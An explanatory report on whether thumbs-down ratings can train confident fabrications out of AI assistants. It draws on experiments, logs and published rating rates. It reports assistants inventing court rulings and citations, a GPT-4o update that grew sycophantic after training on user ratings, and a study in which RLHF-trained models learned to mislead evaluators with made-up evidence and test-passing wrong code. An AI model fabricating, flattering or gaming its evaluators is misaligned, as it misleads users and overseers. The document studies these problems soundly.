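# Can Thumbs-Down Feedback Correct Confident Fabrications in Deployed AI Assistants?

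## What a thumbs-down is, and what counts as a confident fabrication

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in fluent prose, and sometimes they make things up. Most of these products let users rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers use some of these ratings to test and train their models. This suggests a simple remedy in which users flag fabrications and developers train the models to stop producing them.

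In a hypothetical case, a tenant disputing a deposit with a landlord asks an assistant whether any court has ruled on charges for repainting. The assistant answers that an appeal court settled the matter in 2014, names the parties and sums up the judges' reasoning, but there was no such case. The tenant types "thanks, that's a relief" and closes the window. The developer now has a record of a contented user, with no rating and no sign that anything went wrong.

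### Invented, and stated as fact

A *confident fabrication* is an invented claim that an assistant states as fact, with no sign of doubt. The tenant's court ruling is an example, because the assistant invented it and worded it in a way that gave the tenant no reason to check it. Users complain about several other problems in similar terms, and it helps to distinguish them.

If a legal website misdates a real ruling and the assistant repeats the wrong date, the answer is false, but the error came from the website, and a reader who follows the link can find it there. If a higher court overturned the ruling last spring, an answer that still treats it as good law is out of date. A hedged guess ("there may be an appeal ruling on this from around 2014, but check before relying on it") can be just as wrong as the invented case, but it tells the reader to check. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set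 of notes on the system card (the safety and testing document a developer publishes with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, treats this as a matter of calibration, which means expressing the right amount of uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low.

Some users press thumbs-down on answers that contain no error. A tenant, for example, could well do so when the assistant correctly cites a real ruling that favours the landlord.

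A thumbs-down looks the same whether the assistant relied on a bad source, cited a ruling that has since been overturned, or told the user an unwelcome truth. The first problem requires better sources and the second requires newer data, but the third answer needs no correction.

### How often assistants fabricate

Testers mostly use the broader term *hallucination*, and their figures for late 2026 vary widely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 4.2% for the model of that name and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the company's internal hallucination benchmark. On an independent test of factual recall, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, while the lowest rates in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11%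 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

Much of the gap between 4.2% and 59% comes from differences in what each tester counts. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating, Cameron and colleagues, 2025), the independent test, penalises wrong guesses and allows a model to admit ignorance. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that gets 60 out of 100 questions right and has a rate of 59% answers about 24 questions wrongly and declines or partly answers the other 16. The rate therefore describes what a model does when it does not know the answer, and reading it as the share of all answers that are false would greatly overstate how often the model is wrong.

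OpenAI's number is harder to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that the launch page briefly showed 2% and 9.4% before the original figures came back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the model's system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. The models people use also change quickly. Constantin (2026), in *'3x the speed and 60% of the cost'*, reported that Gemini 4 Neon replaced Argon, which had the best rate on the independent test, in the Gemini app in November. None of these figures measures the share of everyday answers that contain a fabrication, and all of them count some plain mistakes as well as fabrications.

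### The route of a thumbs-down

In another version of the tenant example, the tenant searches for the 2014 case, fails to find it and returns to the conversation annoyed.

A thumbs-down starts with a user choosing to press a button. Microsoft's design guidance for AI products describes this kind of feedback as initiated by the user and given on one item of output at a time. The guidance also lists ways this can go wrong before any data exist: users may not know that they can give feedback, what the options mean, or which piece of output a rating applies to.

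The user may then have the option to give a reason, either by choosing from a short list or by typing in a text box. This step matters most for the tenant, who can write in the text box that the case does not exist. The thumbs-down alone gives one bit of information about the whole answer, and it would be the same for an answer that was rude, too long, or correct but disappointing.

The rating then goes into a log. It is useful only if it stays linked to the question, the answer and the version of the model that produced the answer. Microsoft advises product teams to set up a process for interpreting open-ended comments, since a machine may be unable to read them. This advice is slightly dated, because a language model can now sort thousands of such comments.

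From the log, a developer can put the rating to three uses:

- As a *training label*, it marks the answer as bad, and training makes answers like it less likely.
- As a *product metric*, it adds one to a tally, which the developer might use to compare two versions of a model.
- As a *pointer*, it tells someone where to look. A reviewer opens the conversation, searches for the ruling and establishes that there is none.

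The pointer brings a fact about the world into the process when a reviewer looks up the ruling, whereas a label or a tally contains only the tenant's opinion, which happens to be right in this instance.

OpenAI has described something close to all three. According to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tries a candidate model on a small number of users before release and compares aggregate measures, including thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. User approval could substantially affect the release decision at that stage, because OpenAI had until then used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block a launch. In the same post, the company promised to start treating hallucination as a possible reason to hold a model back.

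OpenAI disclosed that it had used thumbs data as an extra reward signal in training the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please, but it still called the signal often useful, since "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Feedback can also serve as a pointer to errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, though it does not specify which button or form they used.

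It is less clear whether thumbs ratings still act as a reward signal in OpenAI's current models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists information that users provide among the training data, which could include ratings, but the phrase is too broad to confirm this. Microsoft advises designers to use ratings for evaluation, deployment decisions and training, but its guidance does not describe what happens to a thumbs-down in its own Copilot. OpenAI's practice also isn't evidence of how Anthropic, Google or Meta use thumbs ratings.

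### From ratings to rewards

A rating that becomes a training label enters late in an assistant's development, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. OpenAI says it next trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model writes several responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

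People cannot read and score every response that a training run produces, so developers often build a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human judgements how to score answers. Usually, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Training an assistant on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

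A thumbs rating usually records one user's reaction to one answer rather than a comparison of two. A developer can still train a reward model on these ratings by having it predict how likely a thumbs-up is for a given prompt and answer. This is attractive because a limited number of ratings can then be used to score any number of unrated answers. If enough users have marked down invented rulings, the reward model may pick up features that those rulings share and give the next one a low score before any user sees it.

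But the reward model learns only what users approved of, and it has no access to court records unless the developer supplies them. Suppose the tenant's question has two candidate answers, one that cites a neat but invented precedent and one in which the assistant admits it found no ruling on the point. If most users cannot tell that the precedent is false, they may well rate the first answer higher, and the reward model will then score it higher too.

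Some notation makes the difficulty exact. Four quantities describe each answer, and each is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- *Y*: the answer is free of fabrication.
- *S*: the user is satisfied with it.
- *R*: the user rated it.
- *F*: the rating was a thumbs-up.

The developer always knows *R*, knows *F* only when *R* = 1, and observes neither *S* nor *Y* directly. If users rate sincerely, *F* equals *S* whenever a rating exists. The tenant's question then has four possible outcomes.

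| What happens | *Y* | *S* | Rating, if the tenant gives one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruling is real and helps the tenant | 1 | 1 | Thumbs-up |
| The ruling is real and favours the landlord | 1 | 0 | Thumbs-down |
| The ruling is invented and the tenant finds out | 0 | 0 | Thumbs-down |
| The ruling is invented and the tenant believes it | 0 | 1 | Thumbs-up |

An unnoticed fabrication, then, has *Y* = 0 and *S* = 1. The tenant might still dislike such an answer for being long-winded, but a thumbs-down for that reason would be unrelated to the fabrication. In the opening example the tenant left without rating, so *R* = 0 and *F* has no value. A rating would have been worse for the developer than none, because the log would have gained a thumbs-up for a case that does not exist.

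Write *x* for the prompt and *a* for the answer. A reward model that learns from thumbs ratings estimates

P(*F* = 1 | *x*, *a*, *R* = 1),

the chance of a thumbs-up among answers that somebody rated. To remove fabrications, the developer needs

P(*Y* = 1 | *x*, *a*),

the chance that the answer is free of them. The two expressions differ in two places, and the two differences have separate causes. The condition *R* = 1 is there because most answers never get a rating. *F* stands where *Y* should be because a rating records what the user believes. If every user rated every answer, the first difference would disappear and the second would be exactly as large as before.

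### The argument to be tested

The hope that thumbs-down feedback can correct confident fabrications rests on four premises:

1. Users notice fabrications.
2. Users who notice a fabrication rate the answer down.
3. The developer can correct the ratings for the users who stay silent.
4. Training on the corrected ratings lowers fabrication instead of hiding it.

A hypothetical example shows how the first three interact. An assistant produces 1,000 answers that contain a fabrication, and users notice the fabrication in 300 of them. Only 5% of users rate an answer, whatever they think of it. If the users who missed the fabrication were all content, the log shows 15 thumbs-downs and 35 thumbs-ups. To correct for the users who didn't rate, the developer multiplies both counts by 20 and gets 300 thumbs-downs and 700 thumbs-ups. This accurately recovers what all 1,000 users thought, but it counts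 700 answers containing fabrications as good.

With real ratings, annoyed users may press the button more or less often than contented ones, so the developer would need a different multiplier for each group. Microsoft warns of a similar bias, in which people with moderate views give no feedback, and recommends bringing in other data when it appears. Better multipliers would fix the shortcomings of the second premise but not those of the first, because the 700 users who believed the fabrication would give it a thumbs-up even if the developer pressed them for an opinion.

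The fourth premise concerns what the assistant learns. A model can get fewer thumbs-downs by inventing fewer rulings or by inventing rulings that are harder to check, such as an unreported decision of a minor court instead of a famous appeal. Either change raises the score, and reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring answers more likely regardless of why they scored higher. A developer could not easily tell from the ratings alone which change had happened.

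How far the four premises must hold depends on the question. The strong question is whether thumbs ratings alone, with no other source of truth, can train confident fabrications away. They can only if all four premises hold, and the first must hold for nearly every kind of fabrication, because users will keep approving any kind they routinely miss. The weak question is whether ratings can help. That requires only that some users notice some inventions and press the button, and that the developer can distinguish those clicks from complaints about tone, length and unwelcome news. A single tenant who writes "this case does not exist" gives a reviewer something to look up, even if everyone else who received the same invented ruling was satisfied.

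## Whether users notice a confident fabrication

The 300 noticed fabrications out of 1,000 in the last example were an assumption. How many users would notice depends first on when they could find out that an answer was fabricated.

A programmer who pastes an invented function into a program sees an error message within a minute. The tenant might learn a week later that the 2014 ruling does not exist, when an adviser tries to look it up. A patient who reads that some vitamin shortens recovery from a sprained ankle by two days will probably never learn that the claim was made up, because the ankle heals anyway and nobody can tell how long it would have taken without the vitamin.

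### Experience goods and credence goods

Economists classify goods by a similar test. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, trace the classification to Phillip Nelson, who in 1970 distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer can judge only after buying or drinking them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. Repairs are typical, and *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that new brake shoes work equally well whether the old ones were faulty or were replaced too early. A bad outcome can also mislead the buyer, since a wisdom tooth that was sound at the last check-up may later start to hurt.

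The invented function is an experience good, because the user can find out that it fails within about a minute of trying it. The invented ruling is also an experience good, but the user finds out later, and only if somebody looks the case up. The vitamin claim is a credence good, because a patient may credit the vitamin for a quick recovery or blame sound advice for a slow one. The category depends on the user as well as the answer, since a sports physician might reject the vitamin claim immediately.

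Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, modelled a competitive market whose customers cannot assess a service before or after buying it, and showed that no equilibrium is free of fraud. The result does not apply directly to AI assistants, because a mechanic profits from an unnecessary repair and an assistant gains nothing comparable from a fabrication. But users are in much the same position as those customers, because people who cannot tell good service from bad cannot punish bad service by leaving or by pressing thumbs-down.

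A fabrication counts as noticed only if the user recognises it as false while they can still rate the answer. That period may be long, since users can often reopen old conversations. But rating is easiest right after the answer appears, and someone who discovers the error a week later has to remember where the claim came from, find the conversation and care enough to mark it down.

Suppose 1,000 answers each contain one fabrication: 200 in code that users run straight away, 300 in citations, and 500 in details that users will never test. Suppose users catch 60% of the fabrications in code, 5% of those in citations while the answer is still on the screen, and none of those in the untested details. They would then notice 120 fabrications in code and 15 in citations. Code would account for 89% of the fabrications they notice, although it contains only 20% of the total.

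### What prompts people to check

Users who are able to detect a fabrication also don't always do so. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people handle AI errors, note that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with invented citations. Those lawyers had the training to check the citations.

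The review divides the process into scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it, successfully or not) and reliance (letting the answer affect a decision). A user can fail at any of these points. Scepticism may be the hardest, because people trying to get something done seldom question whether a cooperative source is telling the truth unless something prompts them to.

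Most of the 18 studies in the review measured reliance, and few measured scepticism directly. None varied the subject matter within a single study to see whether people scrutinise, say, medical claims more than restaurant tips. Sorting answers by when the truth emerges is therefore an argument about when users could catch a fabrication, and nobody has yet tested whether it predicts which ones they catch.

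Users' own accounts suggest that they usually notice a fabrication because it is badly written or obviously absurd. In the survey behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, and more than half of these named poor content quality as the main sign, which a fluent, well-organised fabrication lacks. Another 14% of participants were unsure, including one who had noticed none but could not "rule out being affected".

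*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded electrical activity in the brain while people read AI-generated text. The response to hallucinated words differed from the response to other words only when the reader correctly recognised the hallucination. Electrodes do not pick up everything, but this result offers little support for the idea that a missed fabrication still leaves readers vaguely uneasy and that the unease affects their ratings.

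### Experiments on catching errors

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 programmers, who should have done well because they had time and tools to check ChatGPT's answers. The researchers first put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and found errors in 52% of the answers. That error rate is now out of date. In the user study, each programmer had 20 minutes to judge ChatGPT's answers alongside human ones. The questions came from a set of eight, five of which ChatGPT had answered wrongly. The programmers could search the web, read documentation and run the code, and all of them tested part of at least one answer.

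The 12 participants still failed to identify 39% of the incorrect answers, especially when checking took effort, such as running code in a full development environment or reading long documentation. Seven of them said that ChatGPT's thorough and logical explanations had persuaded them. When participants preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one, it was wrong 77% of the time, but five of the eight answers were wrong, so a random preference would have landed on a wrong one about 62% of the time. The percentages are also rough because the sample was so small, and many of the errors were misunderstandings of the question rather than fabrications. Even so, these participants knew that their job was to find mistakes, unlike somebody using ChatGPT to finish a project.

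Without tools, users are close to guessing when they judge whether an answer is fabricated. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all since replaced, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Each participant saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice questions from academic subjects or short trivia questions. The team scored the judgements by AUC, the probability that a person had more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

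Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60 at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations did not convey it. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right from wrong. Opening with "I am not sure", wording that a confident fabrication by definition lacks, lowered their confidence. In a simulation that matched such wording to the model's internal confidence, people's judgements became more accurate.

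In the same experiments, participants who disagreed with the model did not reliably identify its errors. On the multiple-choice questions, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Doubtful users will therefore give a thumbs-down to some correct answers.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied something closer to confident fabrication. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that rarely appear in online text so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would invent answers, and its answers were almost always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

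In one of the early experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask the AI. In a later one, with 812 participants, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. It helped a little to give participants ten cents for each right answer and take away ten cents for each wrong one. Under that incentive, those with AI consulted it less and got 17% right, but they hardly ever declined to answer. The pattern also held when the advice appeared on the screen without being requested.

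These results matter for ratings because someone who feels sure of an answer has no reason to look it up, unlike someone who still thinks "I don't know". The experiments measure how people treat a fabrication when they meet one. They provide little evidence of how often current assistants go wrong, because the questions were deliberate traps. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered many of the questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest.

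Users can fail to catch a chatbot's errors even when they could work out the answer themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with short reasoning puzzles that need only some arithmetic and a moment's thought. In their first study, of 359 people, most participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who consulted it followed its answer 79.8% of the time.

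People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, compared with 31.5% when a faulty chatbot was available, so some participants must have got puzzles wrong that they would have solved on their own. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of faulty answers rose. Deferring to the chatbot in this way resembles trust bias in web search, where people click a result because it is ranked highly. It means users may miss even a falsehood they could immediately disprove.

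Users can still miss fabrications when they have fact-checking tools. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one such tool during the experiment, yet over-reliance on the chatbot persisted. Some of them checked the chatbot's claim by asking the same chatbot. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot that was warm, specifically when it was wrong.

Developers can, however, make users more likely to notice fabrications. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people rely less on wrong answers that come with sources, which make checking easier, whereas explanations alone can increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. General warnings do much less. The standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. A link to the supposed 2014 ruling would have helped the tenant more than a disclaimer,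 because the tenant could have found within seconds that the link was dead.

### How training on human judgements changes the rate

All of these experiments treat the assistant as fixed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) instead measured how often people caught a model's errors before and after it had trained on signals meant to reflect human judgement. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write tests and run it. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

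For the reading task, the team built one reward model from human judgments of similar arguments and another from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models. For the programming task, the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Change in overall approval |
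|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The reading task offered two options, so evaluators guessing at random would have accepted half of the wrong answers. They accepted more than half of the trained model's wrong answers. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes in the reading task with both versions of the model, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

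Instead, training had changed the model's wrong answers. In the reading task, the model invented evidence for wrong answers both before and after training. The original model's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, but evaluators found the trained model's evidence more convincing. In one case, the trained model made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. In the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's typically failed the first test.

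A model trained on true correctness instead misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The models were small even for 2024, and none of the rewards came from thumbs ratings, so the size of the effect in a modern assistant is unknown. But the result undermines any plan that assumes users notice fabrications at a fixed rate. If a developer measures that rate once and then trains on human approval, the measurement may no longer be accurate.

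### Ratings of real conversations

Evidence from ordinary use, where people choose their own questions, is scarcer than evidence from experiments and harder to interpret. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites an analysis of three million mobile app reviews in which only 1.75% of the reports of AI errors concerned hallucinations. Hallucinations may have been rare, or most reviewers may never have noticed them, and we can't tell which from app reviews.

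Anthropic has better data. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on the company's consumer app. They graded each conversation's risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality, taking over the user's moral judgements, and taking over the user's personal decisions and actions, each on a scale from none to severe. About one conversation in 1,300 received the severe grade for beliefs, which covers an assistant that confirms delusions or provides fabricated information.

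This category is much wider than confident fabrication. In conversations with a moderate or severe risk to beliefs, the most common mechanism was validation, in which the assistant emphatically agreed with something the user already thought, such as that relatives and colleagues were conspiring against them. The second most common was false precision about things nobody could know, and outright fabrication was rare. The ratings of these conversations therefore come mainly from users whose views the assistant had endorsed.

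The team classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs had a higher share of thumbs-ups than rated conversations overall, as did those with the two other risks. The paper shows the size of these gaps only in a chart.

The team also picked out conversations in which the harm seemed to have already happened. Some users had visibly adopted a false belief, with remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and some appeared to have acted on it by ending a relationship or sending a confrontational message. Most of them said they still believed it and expressed no regret, and their conversations again drew a higher share of thumbs-ups than the baseline. The share fell well below the baseline when users had taken an action they seemed to regret,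 such as sending a message the assistant had drafted. For those users the advice was in effect an experience good, because they tried it and saw how it turned out while the conversation was still open.

Part of this contrast follows from the definitions. A conversation counted as actual false belief only if the user showed signs of believing, and believers tend to be satisfied, while regret was one of the signs of a harmful action. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more accurate reply. So the study cannot show that users reward fabrications, but it is evidence against the hope that they notice when something is wrong and rate it down. As Sharma and colleagues observe, if users had found these conversations obviously objectionable, the ratings should have reflected it.

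### Questions on which users do notice

Users still catch many errors. The programmers in the study by Kabir and colleagues identified 61% of the wrong answers, and before feedback training, the students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues rejected about 70% of the wrong programs. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) asked people to review their own conversations with an assistant and flag hallucinations in each reply. They flagged hallucinations, which the paper linked to narrow requests, such as the weather forecast for a particular place or a web address for learning a skill. A user can check either in seconds. But these people were looking for hallucinations because the study had asked them to, and a thumbs button doesn't prompt users to do that.

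Users notice a fabrication most easily when they knew the truth before asking. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* used assistants to shorten texts the participant had written, and discarded any part of the result that seemed unsatisfactory. Users can easily spot an invented sentence in a summary of their own report, or a mention of a meeting that never took place. But this advantage is limited to facts they have witnessed. In the Claude conversations, distorted beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling, and users had no better information about that than the assistant did.

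Evidence on whether expertise helps users notice fabrications is thin. Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, and that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow them. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missed errors, but with only 12 participants they could easily have failed to detect one. A housing lawyer would probably doubt a landmark ruling on repainting that no colleague had ever mentioned. The same lawyer would be less able to spot a fabrication about tax, and experts, like everyone else, mostly ask about things they do not know.

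Users are therefore likely to notice a fabrication when they run the code, follow the link or try the instructions straight away, and when the answer concerns their own documents, work or past. They are unlikely to notice one in a medical detail, a historical aside or a point of law outside their field. Developers need users' help least with code and links, because software can run a program or test a web address before the answer reaches anyone. They need more help with answers about users' own affairs. If an assistant invents a clause in a lease that the tenant has never shown it, the company's fact-checkers have no copy to check, and the tenant may be the only person able to object.

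## Who rates answers, and which answers get rated

The second premise is that users who notice a fabrication, like the tenant who couldn't find the 2014 ruling, press thumbs-down. Few developers publish figures that would test this. The most useful figures, from a coding assistant at Google, suggest that most dissatisfied users never press the button.

### Published rating rates

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed nine weeks of logs from an assistant that Google's developers use, which has thumbs buttons for every answer. They sampled 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests. These developers had about 6,300 conversations and rated about 200 of the roughly 36,000 answers they received.

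Meta reported higher rates for BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot it opened to the public in 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) covers the first weeks of use, and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) covers a far larger set of conversations. People who visit a research demonstration may be more willing to rate answers than people trying to finish work.

Users give ratings much more often when asked. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports that users of a genetics tool were asked for feedback on every completed analysis, and nearly all of them gave it. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) describes an intermediate case, a voice chatbot in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition whose users often quit without giving a score.

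| Deployment | Source | Unit | Share with a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's coding assistant | Nam and colleagues | Answers | 0.6% |
| | | Conversations | 2% |
| BlenderBot 3, larger version | *BlenderBot 3* | Messages | 7% |
| BlenderBot, later data | *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* | Messages | 4.8% |
| | | Conversations | 19% |
| | | Users | 31% |
| Alexa Prize chatbot | *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* | Conversations | Under 50% |
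| Genetics tool, feedback requested | *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* | Submissions per conversation | 86.5% |

The share of feedback differs greatly depending on whether it is counted by user or by message. In Meta's later BlenderBot deployment data, nearly a third of users gave ratings, but 95% of messages went unrated.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft do not appear to have published how often users rate answers from ChatGPT, Claude, the Gemini app or Copilot. Meta has reported that about 0.1% of messages receive a Love reaction, which can only express approval.

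All of these rates cover answers in general, whereas the second premise concerns answers in which the user has noticed a fabrication. An overall rate still limits how high the rate for those answers could be. If developers had noticed an error in 5% of the answers in Google's logs, they could have rated at most 12% of the answers with noticed errors, even if they had rated no others. If they had noticed an error in only 1%, the limit would be 60%, which rules out very little.

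Using the same logs, Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the tone of each developer's next message, on the theory that people react to an answer in how they word their next request. About 7% of messages, or roughly 2,500, were negative, including "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!", and about 1% were positive. The developers gave about 200 ratings, counting both thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Even if every rating had been a thumbs-down on an answer that the developer also complained about, more than nine in ten complaints would have come without a thumbs-down.

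The tone labels were imperfect, though human checkers agreed with 85% of the negative ones in a sample. Many complaints about code also have nothing to do with fabrication. But these developers typed their complaints even though they had a button for reporting them.

### Why users who notice a problem do not rate it

A user who notices a fabrication will rate it only if they care enough to do so, see the button, expect the rating to make some difference, and prefer rating to retyping the question or leaving. If half the remaining users dropped out at each of these four points, about 6% of those who noticed the fabrication would rate it.

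In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (2023), 40 participants rated their willingness to help AI research by giving feedback, and the average was 4.0 out of 5. But saying so in a questionnaire takes little effort. Nam and colleagues attribute the low feedback rate at Google to developers' reluctance to interrupt their work, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from logs alone.

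In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, and 78 who had never given feedback through the product chose a reason. The most common reason, chosen by 27 people, was that they did not know about the option. Another 21 lacked the time or interest, 17 were satisfied and felt no need, and 7 were unsure how to do it. Only one was dissatisfied but doubted that feedback would lead to improvements.

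The survey is weak evidence of how many people rate answers, because the researchers recruited some participants from users who had already given feedback. More than half of those who had used the thumbs buttons said they did so at least every other time they used ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with any rate in the table for unprompted ratings. The survey is better evidence that some users never notice the buttons.

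Doubt about whether ratings matter may be more common than one respondent in 78 suggests. In *What's the purpose of thumbs up/down feedback?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one reply dismisses the buttons as a "customer service feel good" feature. The reply was wrong about at least the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained partly on thumbs ratings, but the user could not have learned this from the screen. Of the 152 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had sent written comments, 17 had received a follow-up.

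Even a user who knows about the button and trusts it has little reason to press it. A thumbs-down gets the tenant nothing, whereas typing "that case doesn't exist, find me a real one" may produce a useful answer, and closing the window is easier than either. Sharma and colleagues, in their study of Claude conversations, point out that people who regret acting on the assistant's advice may never come back to say so. In 2023, ChatGPT users who did come back could not change a rating they had already given. If the tenant had approved the invented ruling and learned the truth a week later, the thumbs-up would have stayed in the log.

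### Four barriers to feedback

In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) from Adobe and Johns Hopkins University studied what people do when a conversation with an assistant goes wrong. They examined the feedback that users type into the chat rather than thumbs ratings, but many of the same obstacles apply to both.

They first held half-hour interviews with 16 people. Eleven regularly used assistants for demanding work such as coding and research, and the other five, who included school teachers and retired people, mostly asked for everyday help. When an answer disappointed them, participants often just rephrased or repeated the request, which one attributed to "sheer laziness". Others started a new chat, tried a different assistant or finished the job themselves. The inexperienced users were especially likely to give up, and several had not realised they could give feedback.

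The researchers analysed the interviews using the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in a cooperative conversation try to be relevant, truthful, clear and suitably informative. They identified four barriers, each of which involves a failure by the assistant and a response by the user that makes matters worse:

- *Common ground*: the assistant loses track of the goal, and the user restarts or gives up instead of steering it back.
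- *Verifiability*: the assistant makes claims without evidence, such as citing papers that do not exist, and the user accepts them because checking takes too long.
- *Communication*: the assistant apologises or guesses instead of asking what the user meant, and the user struggles to explain what is wrong.
- *Informativeness*: the assistant gives too much or too little, and the user replies with something as thin as "try again".

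Difficulty verifying answers matters most for fabrications, and it keeps users from noticing errors they could report. One participant said an assistant invented one or two papers out of every five, yet others admitted to relying on a "gut check" or pasting in answers without thinking when they were short of time. The communication barrier affects people who have noticed an error. The tenant can explain the problem in a few words, but a reader who senses that a summary has distorted a report may struggle to say where.

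In the second study, 20 people each completed two writing tasks, one with ordinary ChatGPT and one with FeedbackGPT, a modified interface the team built. FeedbackGPT let users attach comments to particular passages, compare versions side by side, ask the model to explain its answer, and open a panel where the model asked them about vague complaints. Participants spent at least 20 minutes on each task, and the researchers graded every message in which a participant tried to correct or guide the assistant.

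With FeedbackGPT, the share of these messages that specified what to change rose from 66% to 91%, and the share tied to the goal of the task rose from 32% to 58%. Their average length rose from 242 to 585 characters. The messages did not become significantly clearer, and participants were no more satisfied with the resulting texts. Nine of the 20 participants felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them.

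A better interface can therefore get more detailed feedback from people who have agreed to spend an hour on a study. It is unclear whether it would also help them catch fabrications, because the researchers did not measure how many false claims participants spotted. They did find verifiability problems in about half of the assistant's turns under both interfaces.

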